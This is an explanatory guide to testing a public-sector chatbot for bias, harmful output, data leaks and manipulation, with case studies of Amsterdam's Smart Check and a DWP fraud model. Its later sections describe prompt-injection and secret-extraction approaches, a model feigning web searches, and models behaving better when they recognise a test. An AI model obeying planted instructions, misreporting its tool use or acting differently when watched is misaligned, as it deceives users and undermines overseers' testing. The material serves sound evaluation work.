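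Llama 3's good result may not apply elsewhere. Rickman points to another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, which could have given it an advantage, although the matched pairs limit this.

Later publications cover other tasks, at least one of them with an old model. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) had three specialists rate answers to questions designed to expose bias. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in July 2024 but did not publish until June 2026. *Same child, different risk* examines how language models explain obesity in children from different backgrounds. An earlier review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reports that 15 of 16 studies found gender bias, though many of the models are obsolete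 and researchers who find no bias may be less likely to publish. A council choosing a model now would need to repeat the test on its own records, and Rickman has published the code for it.

### Missing data, small groups and stand-ins

The team must know which group each person belongs to before it can run a parity test. Many services never ask about ethnicity or disability, and people who are asked may decline to answer. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, so the gap measured among them may be larger or smaller than the real one.

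Some teams guess a person's ethnicity from their name. Wrong guesses usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, and a system wrongly flags 20 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everyone else. If the team guesses correctly 80 per cent of the time for both groups, only 31 per cent of the people it labels as minority applicants actually are. The team would then measure rates of about 13 and 10 per cent, a gap of about three percentage points instead of ten.

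Names are more useful in perturbation tests, because the team controls them. But a name can suggest age, class and religion as well as ethnicity, so the team should use many names for each group. Otherwise it may mistake the effect of one old-fashioned name for that of ethnicity. The team can test for dialect in a similar way, by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same question in different forms of English. People who speak the dialect should write or check the rewordings, because a language model may produce a caricature or drop a detail that affects the answer.

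Results for small groups are very uncertain, even with good data. Suppose the test set has 40 applications from one ethnic group. Eight contain serious errors, and the system finds six of them. It also flags four of the 32 sound applications. The intervals for these rates use the same Wilson method as the chatbot's pass rate.

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
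| False positive rate | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 5% to 28% |
| False negative rate | 2 of 8 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| Precision | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The false negative rate is the least certain because it depends on only eight people. Even with 40 sound applications, the team could easily miss serious bias. If the system wrongly flagged 20 per cent of this group in the long run, compared with a known 10 per cent of everyone else, a test of 40 would show a statistically significant difference only about 41 per cent of the time. With 100, that would rise to about 80 per cent. Finding no significant difference in a small group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. The team can collect more cases from that group or combine several rounds of testing.

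Comparing groups on one characteristic at a time can hide bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a system wrongly flags 15 per cent of each of two groups, migrant women and non-migrant men, and 5 per cent of each of two others, migrant men and non-migrant women. If the four groups are of equal size, the rate is 10 per cent for women, men, migrants and non-migrants alike. But testing every combination is difficult. Two sexes, five age bands and six ethnic groups make 60 combinations, so 1,000 cases would provide fewer than 17 for each on average. A team that ran 60 comparisons on a fair system at the usual 5 per cent significance level should also expect about three false alarms. It's better to choose a few combinations in advance, based on who is most likely to suffer harm, and treat differences found in any others as leads to follow up with new data.

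### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which officials used an algorithm to profile parents and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

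The fullest accounts come from a joint investigation by journalists who received the model and its test results from the city. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the people and politics.

Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version:

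| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53% | 35% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 18% | 14% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications | 44% | 26% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and rejected the last as too focused on the model's efficiency. The reason for choosing the second is good, but that measure shows a much smaller gap than the false positive rate in the third row. The gap is smaller because staff had judged more of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, which left fewer sound ones to flag wrongly.

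On the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones among past applications that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among sound applications. This made other characteristics less useful to the model as stand-ins for nationality. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

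The correction widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also widened the gap between full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly, and other applicants. Equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so it may do little more than redistribute the errors.

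The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the public register of algorithms, gives the pilot's dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process and was no better at identifying the people who should be investigated. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

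Part of the failure is simple to explain, because staff had labelled more than half of the applications in the training data as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent in practice. The city probably set the cut-off too low and could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, which includes zero. If the rates were 30 and 36.6 per cent, the same relative gap would be too large to put down to chance.

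The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports says, the city couldn't tell a change in the model's behaviour from a change in the applicants or investigators.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from Deloitte.

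Parity tests can't settle whether a city should score its poorest residents at all, and some critics had opposed the project whatever the tests showed. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring everyone was "disproportionate" because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. He also objected to judging people by data on others' past behaviour, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were missing out on benefits.

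Others thought the city had given up too easily. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant a return to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased. When the investigation appeared in June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Berkers's criticism is fair, but it doesn't justify using Smart Check, which in the pilot was no more accurate than the caseworkers and shared their bias against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot served its purpose by exposing a fault that the tests on past applications had missed. The city's register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the old process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

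### A known disparity in Universal Credit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found disparities in a similar model and kept using it. People who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The model flags requests that look fraudulent, and a member of staff approves or rejects each one.

DWP assessed the model in February 2024 but released the analysis only after a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP published its next assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often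 staff then rejected the request. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff rejected the request. In the table, 1 means parity with the comparison group, and DWP calls a disparity "notable" if the figure is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
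| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Claimants aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

DWP treats a result as good if both figures move in the same direction, because a group with more fraudulent requests should have more referrals. By that standard, it accepted the results for people aged 16 to 34, couples and people who reported an illness, but found problems with the results for non-UK nationals and the older age groups.

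This standard can approve a system that wrongly refers one group more often. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 1,000 single claimants and half of those referrals are correct, so 50 are wrong. DWP's ratios then imply that it refers 83 of every 1,000 couples, with 10 referrals correct and 73 wrong. The model therefore wrongly refers couples more often, even though it refers them less often overall. Non-UK nationals would also do badly on Amsterdam's measure. The model referred them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and no greater a proportion of those referrals were correct, so non-UK nationals were at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred.

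Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP measured. DWP analyses other characteristics only when at least 70 per cent of claimants have answered its voluntary equality questions, and too few of those referred had done so. It therefore could not test any combinations of characteristics either. It included nationality as useful background, stating that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it.

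DWP concluded that discrimination raised "minimal concerns" and that it could reasonably keep using the model while retraining it. A person makes every decision without knowing that the model referred the case, and staff also receive randomly chosen requests. Legitimate claimants whom the model referred waited a median of one extra day. DWP found the model about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, and argued that checking everybody instead would burden all claimants.

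These safeguards reduce the harm from a wrongful referral, but a day's delay may matter to someone asking for an advance because they have no money. The analysis also can't detect wrongful rejections, because DWP counts a referral as correct when staff reject an honest person who struggles to provide evidence.

Campaigners want stronger action. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls on the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities and criticises it for withholding details. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* welcomes DWP's promise to publish its analyses but says the department must do more on fairness and transparency. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had found that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning".

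In December 2025, Neil Couling, the DWP official responsible for fraud, told MPs that fraudsters hide among people with protected characteristics, for example by claiming to be disabled, so a model that finds fraudsters will seem to target disabled people (Public Accounts Committee, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). The department has therefore renamed its fairness assessment an "effectiveness" assessment. Couling also said that pensioners and people from abroad usually can't get Universal Credit, so the model picks out the exceptions who can.

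Couling's point about fraudsters is a good reason not to judge the model by referral rates alone. But DWP can still count the legitimate claimants in each group whom the model wrongly referred, since staff identify them when they approve the payment. The point about pensioners may explain the result for people over 66, but it is much less convincing for those aged 45 to 65. Sarah Olney MP raised this at the hearing, and Couling replied that pensioners can have much younger partners.

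*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's most senior official, reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. Such small savings weaken the argument that the disparity is proportionate to the fraud prevented, although other controls may depend partly on what the model finds. Retraining was under way at the time of the hearing. In July 2026, the department wrote to the committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

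In August 2026, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK after Brexit, closed its own inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that confidential evidence had satisfied the IMA that the safeguards were effective and that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. That evidence may have included more, but the absence of nationality from the inputs is weak reassurance, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either.

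## Testing for harmful outputs and misuse

Most people who use the council's chatbot will ask about help with rent, but a few will abuse it, describe a crisis at home or try to make it do something it shouldn't. A test set sampled from everyday enquiries contains hardly any of these conversations, so teams need separate tests for harmful or prohibited content, leaks of sensitive data and manipulation. Once a team has decided which of these risks apply, it has to define exactly what counts as a failure.

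### Harmful content and unnecessary refusals

The usual measure of harmful content is the violation rate, the share of responses that break a written set of rules. Some rules suit almost any system, such as a ban on helping with violent crime. Others are specific to the organisation. For example, the council might forbid its chatbot to comment on political parties.

Public test sets cover the common harms. The open version of AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, has 100 prompts for each of 12 kinds of harm. IMDA warns that general sets may miss local slang and euphemisms. Singapore's government technology agency has built a set in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil for this reason. IMDA also recommends mixing openly malicious prompts with borderline and innocent ones.

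A pass-or-fail mark works for clear cases but less well for a subject like self-harm, where IMDA suggests a graded scale. If a resident facing eviction writes that they can't go on, a flat refusal is a terrible answer, even though it contains nothing harmful. The council's marking criteria should require a kind reply and a crisis line number.

A chatbot that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero, so teams also measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that the system declines. XSTest, a public test set, contains 200 prompts that a system should refuse and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as a question about making one's wife "explode with laughter". The council should write its own safe prompts, because its chatbot may rightly decline that question as off-topic. One example is "My landlord says he'll kill me if I report the damp. Can I get help if I move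 out?", which mentions violence but deserves a full answer.

A stricter setting can make a chatbot refuse more ordinary requests. In an invented example, one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful request. Version A of the chatbot complies with 1 per cent of harmful requests and refuses 2 per cent of ordinary ones. Version B complies with 4 per cent of harmful requests and refuses 0.2 per cent of ordinary ones.

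| In 100,000 conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful answers | 1 | 4 |
| Ordinary requests wrongly refused | 1,998 | 200 |

Version A prevents three harmful answers but turns away about 1,800 more residents, or 600 for each harmful answer prevented. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers could help someone hurt a child, but not if they are merely rude. The council should measure the refusal rate for this comparison on everyday enquiries, because the system will refuse prompts written to look dangerous far more often than it refuses most residents' questions.

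Wrong refusals often come from a filter that screens messages before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Many filters give each text a risk score and block anything above a cut-off. If a filter blocked the question about the damp, the team can look up the question's score. A score just above the cut-off suggests that the cut-off is too low, while a very high score suggests that the filter can't distinguish a threat from a report of a threat.

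### Leaks of sensitive data

To test for leaks, a team lists the data the system can access and who is allowed to see each item. It then measures which kinds of data leak, how often and how easily. It is also a failure if the system refuses to give people information they are entitled to, for example by not telling a resident the status of their own claim.

Testers can plant a made-up secret in the system, which makes a leak easy to recognise and harms nobody. IMDA did this in January 2026, when more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries came to Singapore for a three-hour competition. Each tried to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, in English and in a regional language. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

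| General approach | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the purpose of a request through language or dialect | 48% | 59% |
| Changing how the text is written or encoded | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

IMDA concludes that security work in English doesn't carry over to other languages, and the second row strongly supports this. But IMDA overstates how well the English applications did. It says they consistently put their safety rules first against the last approach, but that approach worked on 46 per cent of attempts. The applications ran on two fairly small open models, so a product built on a stronger model might do better. Identical prompts also leaked the secret sometimes but not always, so a single blocked attempt is weak evidence of safety.

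AI agents can leak data even when nobody attacks them. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint test with South Korea of agents doing routine work, such as customer service. According to BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, the best model in Singapore's part of the test handled data safely in 57 per cent of runs, and was both safe and correct in 40 per cent. Agents often leaked data because they misunderstood the context or invented details. If the council lets its chatbot look up claims and send emails, testers need to check what data it shared at every step and with whom, even when the resident gets the right answer.

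### Manipulation

In direct manipulation, a user writes something intended to override the system's rules. In indirect manipulation, someone puts instructions in a document, email or web page that the system will read later. A chatbot that reads only the council's own pages has little exposure to indirect manipulation, but a tool that summarises letters from the public has a lot.

The test has to specify what the attacker is trying to make the system do, such as promise a payment, and the attack succeeds if the system does it. Testers record the share of attempts that succeed and the number of messages each success took. If the system can act as well as write, they should check its actions, because it might produce a sensible summary of a letter after following an instruction in the letter to change the sender's record.

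A defence can also fail by being overcautious. Genuine letters often contain instructions, such as "please ring my daughter instead of me", and a tool that rejected them all would be useless. The test set therefore needs many harmless letters like this as well as hostile ones.

### Planning a red-teaming exercise

In red teaming, people or programs probe a system for failures that a fixed test set would miss. The team should test the complete system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, describes red teaming as imitating real attacks on complete systems to go beyond safety tests of the model alone.

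IMDA distinguishes open-ended exercises, in which testers explore freely, from targeted ones, in which they get a list of specific harms with examples and try to produce them. Open-ended exercises suit a team that doesn't know what might go wrong. A council with a new chatbot could begin with a day of open-ended testing, then plan targeted sessions on whatever looked worrying.

The choice of testers depends on the aim. Security specialists know common methods of attack, benefits advisers can spot advice that would make someone lose their home, and residents notice insults or assumptions that the other two groups would miss. Some exercises recruit very widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews a virtual exercise run for NIST in autumn 2024 that was open to all US residents.

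The plan should also set rules for the testers. In its 2026 competition, IMDA banned testers from trying to overload the system and from sharing answers. It advises organisers to protect testers from long exposure to distressing material, and to keep scoring simple because people apply complicated scales inconsistently. Testers can mark the responses themselves, but independent markers are better when there are prizes for finding failures.

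### The nine-country exercise of 2024

In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a large targeted exercise to test four language models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, for cultural bias. All four models are now out of date, but the method is still instructive. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes it in detail.

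Experts in language, sociology and culture from nine Asia-Pacific countries first agreed on the biases that most concerned them. India added caste to the standard categories, and South Korea added physical appearance. In November, 54 experts met in Singapore and wrote prompts in English and their regional languages. They had to behave like ordinary users, without trying to hack the models, and could use at most three prompts per attempt. When a response seemed biased, the tester flagged it and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected the flag.

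| | Flagged responses | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| Regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Total | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |

A further 308 people took part online in December, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 flags.

The last column, which IMDA calls the success rate, measures how often annotators agreed with testers. At one point IMDA mistakenly describes such a figure as the share of all prompts that produced bias. The total leaves out every response that testers saw and did not flag. The models' safeguards may well have been weaker in regional languages, as IMDA suggests. But stricter marking in English could produce the same gap, because IMDA's staff marked the English responses and an annotator from each country marked the others.

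The scoring rules also influenced the results. Testers earned three points for a success with one prompt but only one point for a success with three, and they obtained 86 per cent of the accepted responses with a single prompt. Some prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, and IMDA noticed that it might be picking the first one named, which testers could have checked by swapping the order.

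The exercise showed that experts could find cultural bias in every country they covered without hacking. IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project, because annotators disagreed about what was harmful and struggled to label borderline cases yes or no.

### People, automated tools and the Global AI Assurance Pilot

Automated red-teaming tools use a language model to write a prompt, score the system's reply and revise the prompt until the attack works or the tool stops. They can try far more variations than people can and repeat the tests after every update. They work best when success is easy to recognise, such as when the attack tries to make the system reveal a planted secret.

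People are better than automated tools at judging subtle harms and at inventing approaches that nobody has programmed. A tool that keeps revising its prompts to get a high score may exploit its judge's mistakes, so that some of its "successes" are harmless answers that the judge misclassified. Somebody should read a sample of these successes before the team reports a failure rate. A team with a small budget could use a tool to search widely and have its experts focus on the results and on the topics where a mistake would do the most harm.

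Both approaches were used in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot paired 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The Foundation required an outside firm to test each application as a whole, and accepted only products that were live or about to go live. Almost all were already in use, so for most of them the pilot was not a condition of release.

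The testing firm Prism Eval used an automated tool to test AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot for travellers, for six kinds of harm, including misinformation and hate. The tool refined its prompts according to how unsafe each reply was. Another firm, AIDX, tested a public health chatbot with about 500 standard cases and 700 adversarial prompts. An AI agent also held longer conversations with the chatbot, which exposed a gradual build-up of misinformation that single questions would not have revealed. IMDA reports that the tests had to include realistic user behaviour as well as artificial prompts.

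AIDX scored replies on a five-point scale from full refusal (safest) to complete compliance with an inappropriate request. This scale is reasonable for dangerous requests, but a chatbot that refused to discuss any symptom would score well too. A health service would need a second score for helpfulness.

The pilot's main conclusions are about how to test, and they don't show how safe the 17 products were. Participants found choosing tests and interpreting the results harder than running the tests. They rarely used public test sets, except to check content safety in products for the public, and nobody had suitable test data ready. Most of the testing firms used their own platforms, which were difficult to install in the time available on the network of the organisation they were working with. A public body that wants outside testing should therefore arrange access and anonymised data well before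 the testers arrive.

### Turning findings into permanent tests

A red-team finding is most useful if the team can reproduce it, so the tester should save the whole conversation and the system's version and settings. Developers then rerun the conversation several times, because a failure that appears once in ten runs could easily not appear, by chance, after an ineffective fix.

Next, the team writes down what the system should have done and adds the case to its regression tests. It should also add a few rewordings, because developers may otherwise block one sentence and leave the weakness in place. Withholding some of these rewordings from the developers makes the test harder to game. The team should also include at least one similar request that deserves an answer, to check whether the fix has made the chatbot refuse too much.

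In 2024, IMDA rewarded short attempts partly because single prompts are easy to turn into a test set, and said it would use the data to build benchmarks for cultural bias. But a test set made this way provides little information about failures that develop over a long conversation.

### Why a red-team success rate is not an everyday failure rate

Red teamers look for failures, while most users don't. Suppose that testers make 500 attempts to get a harmful answer from the council's chatbot and 60 succeed, or 12 per cent. The rate in normal use depends on how many conversations are attacks:

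failure rate in use = (share of attacks × success rate of attacks) + (share of ordinary conversations × failure rate in ordinary conversations).

If one conversation in 2,000 is an attack as skilled as the red team's, and 12 per cent of those attacks succeed, they will cause about six failures in 100,000 conversations. If the chatbot also gives a harmful answer in one ordinary conversation in 1,000, that adds about 100 more failures, which the red team's figure does not measure. The 12 per cent figure can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker, who has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

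OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5.4's failure rates both on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and in a large sample of real ChatGPT conversations.

| Type of prohibited content | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures in real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
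| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |

Replies to the difficult prompts about harassment failed more than 300 times as often as replies in real use. Replies to difficult prompts about violence failed 2.5 times as often as replies to those about sexual content, but in real use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. A developer who ranked problems by failure rates on the difficult prompts would misjudge which ones users meet most.

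### Simulating deployment

Williams and colleagues developed a way to forecast, before release, how often a model will fail in everyday use. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, choose user messages at random and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They finalise the instructions an LLM judge will use to recognise each kind. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the judge marks as failures. After release, the researchers run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the failure rate with the forecast.

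The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 kinds of failure, from prohibited content to deceiving users about the use of tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before release. They improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results from real use. These are some of the final figures, per 100,000 replies:

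| Type of failure | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, though the harassment forecast got the direction of change wrong. That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check whether a system meets a precise pass mark.

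The real rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 of the study's 27 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those 13 (92 per cent), compared with seven (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

A simpler forecast assumes that failure rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate than this overall. It was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. This is an advantage because large changes matter most to a release decision, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change.

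The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live settings, and estimate that a perfect match would have cut the worst error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. In a retrospective check, their audit found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

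Other limits are harder to remove. The method tests one reply at a time, so it can't fully show how users and the model would respond to each other. Its results also depend on the judge. New features may attract requests that nobody made before. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, so red teaming is still necessary for rare but catastrophic failures.

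Agents pose a further problem, because replaying their work could send real emails or change real files. For coding agents, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had the original files and records of past responses, a judge did little better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones.

The companies that run the models have the best data for such forecasts. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data, so outside researchers can still learn something from it.

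The council could use a small version of this method to test an update. It might replay 2,000 past conversations, with residents' permission and without their personal details, and have advisers mark a sample of the new answers. Even if none of the 2,000 answers were harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as one in 670. Before the first release, the council has no conversations to replay, and old emails are only a rough substitute.

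### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in normal use, which makes a good result less convincing. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as questions written in the style of an exam. The share of simulated deployments labelled as tests was much closer to that for real conversations.

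Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility of such a test in 1 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on the type of test. In real conversations, the rate was about one in 5,500.

The model reasoned about how its work would be overseen in 62 to 76 per cent of those tests, compared with 0.12 per cent of real conversations. Such reasoning doesn't always change what a model does, but Williams and colleagues found that it influenced the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated deployments. If a model is suspicious in most runs of a test, evaluators have few runs in which it isn't to use for comparison, and can't easily tell whether its good behaviour would continue elsewhere.

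Models that behave differently when they suspect a test are a serious problem for developers who need to know whether a powerful model would deceive them. The problem matters much less for the accuracy of a council chatbot, since a model has no obvious reason to answer a question about savings limits better when it suspects a test. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ordinary maths and coding tests, they found no mention in its reasoning of being tested for misbehaviour. For most tools, unrealistic test questions are a more likely source of error.

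A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and this is a greater concern when the test involves temptation or danger. The model may refuse a crude harmful prompt that it recognises as a test but comply with a subtler request from a real user. An agent with access to residents' records may take more care with an account called "Test User 1" than with a real resident's account. The council can reduce both risks by copying the wording of real messages, using realistic made-up records and running the tests in the same set-up as the live service. After release, it can compare the test results with a sample of real conversations.

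## Releasing in stages and keeping checks running

By the end of testing, the council may have dozens of scores for its chatbot, some good and some worrying. The council then has to decide whether the chatbot goes live, for whom and on what terms. It also has to decide which tests to keep running, because the model, the benefit rules and residents' questions will all change.

### From a scorecard to a decision

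A scorecard sets each result beside the pass mark that the team chose before testing. These figures are invented.

| Test | Pass mark | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to 400 everyday questions | 90% | 93% (90% to 95%) | Pass |
| Correct answers to 50 questions about eviction | 95% | 88% (76% to 94%) | Fail |
| Gap in accuracy between fluent and less fluent writers, 200 questions each | At most 5 points | 4 points (−1 to 9) | Inconclusive |
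| Dangerous replies to 300 messages about self-harm | None | None (up to 1%) | Pass |
| Time to switch the chatbot off | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Pass |

In *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, testers finish with one of three recommendations: proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework. The council could rework the eviction answers before releasing the chatbot, or release it on two conditions. The chatbot would pass every eviction question to an adviser until it scored 95 per cent in a fresh test, and only two districts would have access until the council had enough data on the language gap.

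Both conditions protect residents in the meantime. A condition such as "Improve the eviction answers by spring" would not, because residents would receive the bad answers until then. Each condition also needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence for missing it.

Britain's Central Digital and Data Office has tried to standardise the pass marks. Its reference model for public bodies, *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), sorts AI systems into four risk tiers with minimum scores for each. The council's chatbot would probably belong in the second-highest tier, which includes advice to citizens that has real consequences. That tier requires at least 92 per cent accuracy, so the council's mark of 90 would be too low. It also allows an accuracy gap of no more than five percentage points between protected groups, and unsupported claims in no more than 2 per cent of outputs.

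Fixed minimums make it harder for a hurried team to set a low pass mark, but a small test can't show whether a system meets them. With 100 questions per group and accuracy of about 92 per cent, the margin of error on the gap in accuracy between two groups is about 7.5 points, which is larger than the gap CDDO allows. CDDO asks for a confidence interval only on accuracy in the highest tier, but reporting one in every tier would be sensible.

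### Who signs and what an outside tester adds

The testers should recommend whether to release the system, but a senior official should decide, because the decision means accepting a risk on the public's behalf. CDDO makes the senior responsible owner, the official answerable for the whole project, accountable for going live. However, CDDO's model describes the department's assurance board as approving the release in one place and as only being consulted in another. After a bad release, the official and the board could each blame the other. It's better for one person to sign off the release and to file the board's advice, including any objections, with the signature.

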